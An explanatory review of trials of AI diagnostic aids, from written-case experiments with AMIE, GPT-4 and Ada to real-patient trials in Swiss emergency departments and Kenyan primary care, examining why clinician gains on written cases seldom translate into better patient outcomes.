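Experiments with deliberate errors measure how clinicians respond to a wrong list. Researchers test whether a tool does more good than harm by comparing clinicians' diagnoses with and without its unaltered output, including any mistakes. Most of these comparisons use written cases with known answers. The few that follow real patients have less encouraging results.

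### Written cases

Diagnostic programs that preceded language models helped clinicians a little. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 review, covers QMR, Iliad and newer programs such as Isabel, which suggests diagnoses based on a patient's characteristics and symptoms. In two of the studies, the program listed the right diagnosis first in 28% and 23% of cases. In others, the right diagnosis was among the first ten in 44% to 78% of cases. The review found only small improvements when clinicians reconsidered their diagnoses after using a program, according to *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol of a later trial. Most of the reviewed studies also had a high risk of bias.

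In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google's AMIE as an aid for 20 clinicians on 302 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case and listed their diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could also ask AMIE questions.

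| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE and search | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Clinicians who used AMIE included the right diagnosis in their lists more often than clinicians who used search, but they ranked it first hardly more often. A longer list is still useful if it leads a doctor to order the right test. Clinicians with AMIE included the right diagnosis less often than AMIE did alone. They typically asked it only two questions, so they may have left out diagnoses they never saw rather than ones they rejected.

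#### Before or after the physician's own opinion

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused those cases with a GPT-4 system instructed to collaborate. The system ranked five diagnoses by likelihood, then compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed.

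Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own answers first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that was not significant. Physicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

Everett and colleagues call these figures diagnostic accuracy, but only two of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis. The rest were for plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. After seeing the AI's analysis, the AI-second group improved by about 15 percentage points on the final diagnosis and next steps, which together were worth four points. Their scores on this part rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

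The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of their improvement to 82% could come from a second look at the case. The AI-first group's 85% avoids this problem because those physicians answered only once, but physicians who know an AI opinion is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to designing the AI for collaboration, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same as in 2024. Their physicians were also more used to such tools, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, which would have shown how much the new design contributed.

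#### Faster without being more accurate

Prof. Valmed is a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a trial in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published rheumatology cases with or without the system. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*.

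Physicians using the AI system Prof. Valmed were about as accurate as a control group using conventional resources, but faster. They put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% in the control group, and took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206. They also improved on their initial answers, which were right 22% of the time before they consulted the system.

After the physicians used Prof. Valmed, their average confidence rose by 18 points, from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose by 11 points. Only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using the system, which is a poor result for a tool that doctors are supposed to be able to override.

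The accuracy results come from only three cases and could easily differ for other diseases. The time saving may not generalize either. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with a language model were more accurate than those with conventional resources but took longer per case (505 seconds compared with 287).

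In *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system*, 102 medical students diagnosed three rheumatology cases with or without Ada, a symptom checker. Averaged over the cases, students put the right diagnosis first 53% of the time without Ada and 50% with it. Ada alone did so only 28% of the time, so the students had little to gain from following it.

### A list that changes during a consultation

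In most of these studies, the clinician received the whole case at once. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians instead questioned simulated patients by voice. Each physician saw 20 patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a system from the company Medsys AI listened and displayed suggested questions and a list of diagnoses with brief reasons, which changed as the conversation went on. The paper lists Medsys AI among its authors' affiliations.

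Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the AI and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 11% longer with the AI.

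Physicians without the AI could not look anything up. In McDuff and colleagues' experiment, search alone made clinicians considerably more accurate, so the 12-point gain is probably larger than it would be in a clinic where doctors can use references.

The AI also generated suggestions in the consultations where physicians couldn't see them. This makes it possible to calculate how often the physician's first diagnosis was right when the AI's main suggestion was right, and how often when it was wrong.

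| AI's main suggestion | Physician right, suggestion hidden | Physician right, suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| Wrong | 30% (14 of 47) | 12% (6 of 51) |

Seeing a right suggestion raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it about as much. If physicians always responded this way, the AI would improve their first diagnosis only if its main suggestion was right more than half the time. It was right in 62% of these consultations. These estimates are based on small counts and are not adjusted for repeated physicians and cases. In Cusacovich and colleagues' adjusted analysis, physicians agreed with wrong suggestions more often when they could see them (55.8% compared with 38.8%), but the difference was not significant.

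The AI seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 7.7 points. But the researchers measured difficulty by how often physicians without the AI got each case wrong in this same experiment. If the few physicians who saw a case without the AI all happened to get it right, the case counted as easy, and the AI group could only match them or do worse. Some of this pattern would therefore appear by chance even if the AI helped equally with every case.

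### Emergency patients in Switzerland

Early studies with real patients measured changes in doctors' plans. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, using Isabel raised the average number of diagnoses doctors considered per child from 2.2 to 3.2, and they ordered slightly more tests. Considering more diagnoses helps a child only if it leads to better care.

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports the DDX-BRO trial, in which four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with the diagnostic decision support system Isabel Pro and periods of usual care. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, fever of unknown origin, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. During the Isabel periods, the resident physician entered the findings right after taking the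 history and examining the patient, then received a list of possible diagnoses.

The researchers looked for four signs that the diagnosis might have been poor: unscheduled medical care, a changed diagnosis, death within 14 days, or an unexpected transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

| | With Isabel | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four signs | 18% | 18% |
| Changed diagnosis | 7% | 9% |
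| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| No alternative diagnosis recorded at discharge | 79% | 78% |

The adjusted odds ratio for any of the four signs was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). If the rate without Isabel is 18%, the rate with it could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 23%. This rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

A few secondary results differed between the groups. Diagnoses changed less often among women in the Isabel group (7% compared with 13%), but not among men. But more patients in the Isabel group needed unscheduled care within seven days (10% compared with 7%). With so many comparisons, these differences could easily be due to chance.

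Doctors used Isabel for all but 40 of the 559 patients in its group, after repeated reminders from study nurses, so low use doesn't explain the result. What they did with the suggestions is less clear. They were no more likely to record an alternative diagnosis at discharge, but they may have considered extra possibilities and ruled them out by then. Hautz and colleagues left for separate publication two important measures, how often the list included the right diagnosis and when and how often doctors consulted it. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, a later analysis of the trial's data, is instead about how to measure changed diagnoses.

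In heise online's *Study: AI does not prevent misdiagnoses*, Hautz concludes that "currently available AI will not solve the problem of misdiagnosis." That conclusion is too broad, because the trial tested only one program, in 2022 and 2023, and did not test the language-model systems now in use.

### Primary care patients in Kenya

A larger trial tested a language model that checks the clinician's work instead of ranking diagnoses. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present, and alerts them to possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. With the tool's help, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed the defect without the tool.

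*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77), even though the raw rate was slightly higher. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, which could explain the reversal. The 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers estimate a benefit of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That would matter across a large health service, but it is hard to detect when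 only 2% of patients have a treatment failure.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the notes from the AI group higher, including on whether the recorded diagnosis was appropriate (odds ratio 1.74). NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents the higher ratings as evidence of better decisions. They may be, but a tool that checks notes can also improve them without changing how clinicians treat patients. Correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups.

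The clinical officers often did not fully follow good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had issued its most serious alert and considered about 92% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%.

### A risk score that came after the plan

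The MARS-ED trial tested a risk score rather than a diagnosis. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,303 patients at a Dutch emergency department to standard care with or without a score for the risk of death within 31 days. The score used routine laboratory results, age and sex. Doctors saw it only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan.

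The score predicted deaths better than the doctors' intuition, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76. The score was higher than the doctor expected for 26.6% of patients (roughly 170), but doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients in the score group.

The timing may have contributed, because a doctor who has already made a plan needs a reason to revise it. A high risk of death is a weak reason, since the score doesn't suggest a diagnosis or a test, and the doctor may already be doing everything useful for a very sick patient. Showing the score to some doctors before they made a plan would have tested whether the timing mattered.

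### Why gains on written cases may not reach patients

A written case already contains the findings that someone thought important, so, as Hautz and colleagues point out, only the reasoning can go wrong. In an emergency department, a doctor may never ask about the symptom that matters, or may be interrupted while treating several patients. A program can't use a finding that nobody has collected, but a program that suggests questions, such as Medsys, might prompt the doctor to collect it.

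The AI also has to be good enough to help its users. The trials in the table used different measures, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Trial | Without the AI | With the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, right diagnosis among the first ten | 44.5% (with search) | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| ALLIANCE, first diagnosis right | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
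| Ada, first diagnosis right | 53% | 50% | 28% |

Clinicians improved with AI in the two trials where the AI alone outperformed them, but not in the other two. Even when they improved, they remained somewhat less accurate than the AI alone. Roemer and colleagues found an exception, in which students using the language model did better than the model alone. High scores for an AI working alone, such as MAI-DxO's, therefore give only a rough idea of how much it would help a doctor.

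#### How a benefit shrinks

A useful list can have little measurable effect on patients. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 emergency patients would leave with a wrong diagnosis without the list. The list includes the right diagnosis for 70 of them, and doctors adopt it for 35. A senior doctor or a later test would have corrected the mistake anyway for 15 of those 35, so 20 patients benefit. The list also leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis in eight other patients, leaving a net 12 fewer misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients.

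If each avoided misdiagnosis also removed one of the signs counted in DDX-BRO, the rate would fall from 18% to 16.8%. A trial would need about 16,000 patients per group to detect that difference reliably. DDX-BRO had about 600 per group and was designed to detect a drop of five percentage points.

In DDX-BRO, a consultant discussed every patient before the patient left the department. A list might help more in a clinic where one doctor works alone. The Kenyan trial comes closer to that setting, but many of its patients had infections, and very few had a treatment failure, which left the AI few failures to prevent.

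The outcome measure also makes any effect harder to detect, because it counts many events that better diagnosis would not have prevented, such as a return visit for pain from a correctly diagnosed illness. When other doctors reviewed a sample of 100 DDX-BRO records, they found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the patients counted as having a possible diagnostic problem (those with one of the four signs) and 4% of those with none.

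#### When the advice arrives

Experiments with written cases give some support for early advice. Hautz and colleagues cite an experiment in which 190 students and doctors produced better lists of diagnoses when they used Isabel early. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group on the final diagnosis and next steps, although overall scores were similar.

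The AI tended to repeat the diagnoses of physicians who answered first, which may explain some of that difference. A developer could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

Early advice is not enough by itself to improve patient outcomes. In the DDX-BRO trial, doctors consulted Isabel soon after the examination, before ordering further tests, but their patients did no better. Hautz and colleagues suggest that even this may have been too late, because doctors form their first ideas about the diagnosis while taking the history.

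### Whether any trial isolates the effect of probabilities

None of these trials varied only the probabilities, and neither did the experiments on display formats. Most of the tools gave diagnoses or alerts without stating a probability for each. Isabel, for example, sorts its suggestions into "more likely", "likely" and "less likely", according to *Cracking the code*. Everett and colleagues' system ranked its diagnoses by likelihood, and they name well-calibrated confidence as a future improvement. In ALLIANCE, the physicians estimated the probabilities themselves.

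Ada reported a probability for each diagnosis, but the students in the control group had no list, so the trial tested the whole tool rather than the probabilities alone. The probabilities were also misleading, because in many situations Ada gave a wrong diagnosis a higher average probability than the right one. The lack of benefit is therefore weak evidence about what calibrated probabilities would do.

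A hospital trial could isolate the effect of the probabilities by alternating periods when doctors see them with periods when they see only the ranking. But adding percentages to a list probably makes less difference than adding the list itself, so a trial that measured patient outcomes might need even more than 16,000 patients per group. Written or simulated cases are a more practical way to answer this question, as long as the AI's probabilities are calibrated for those cases.
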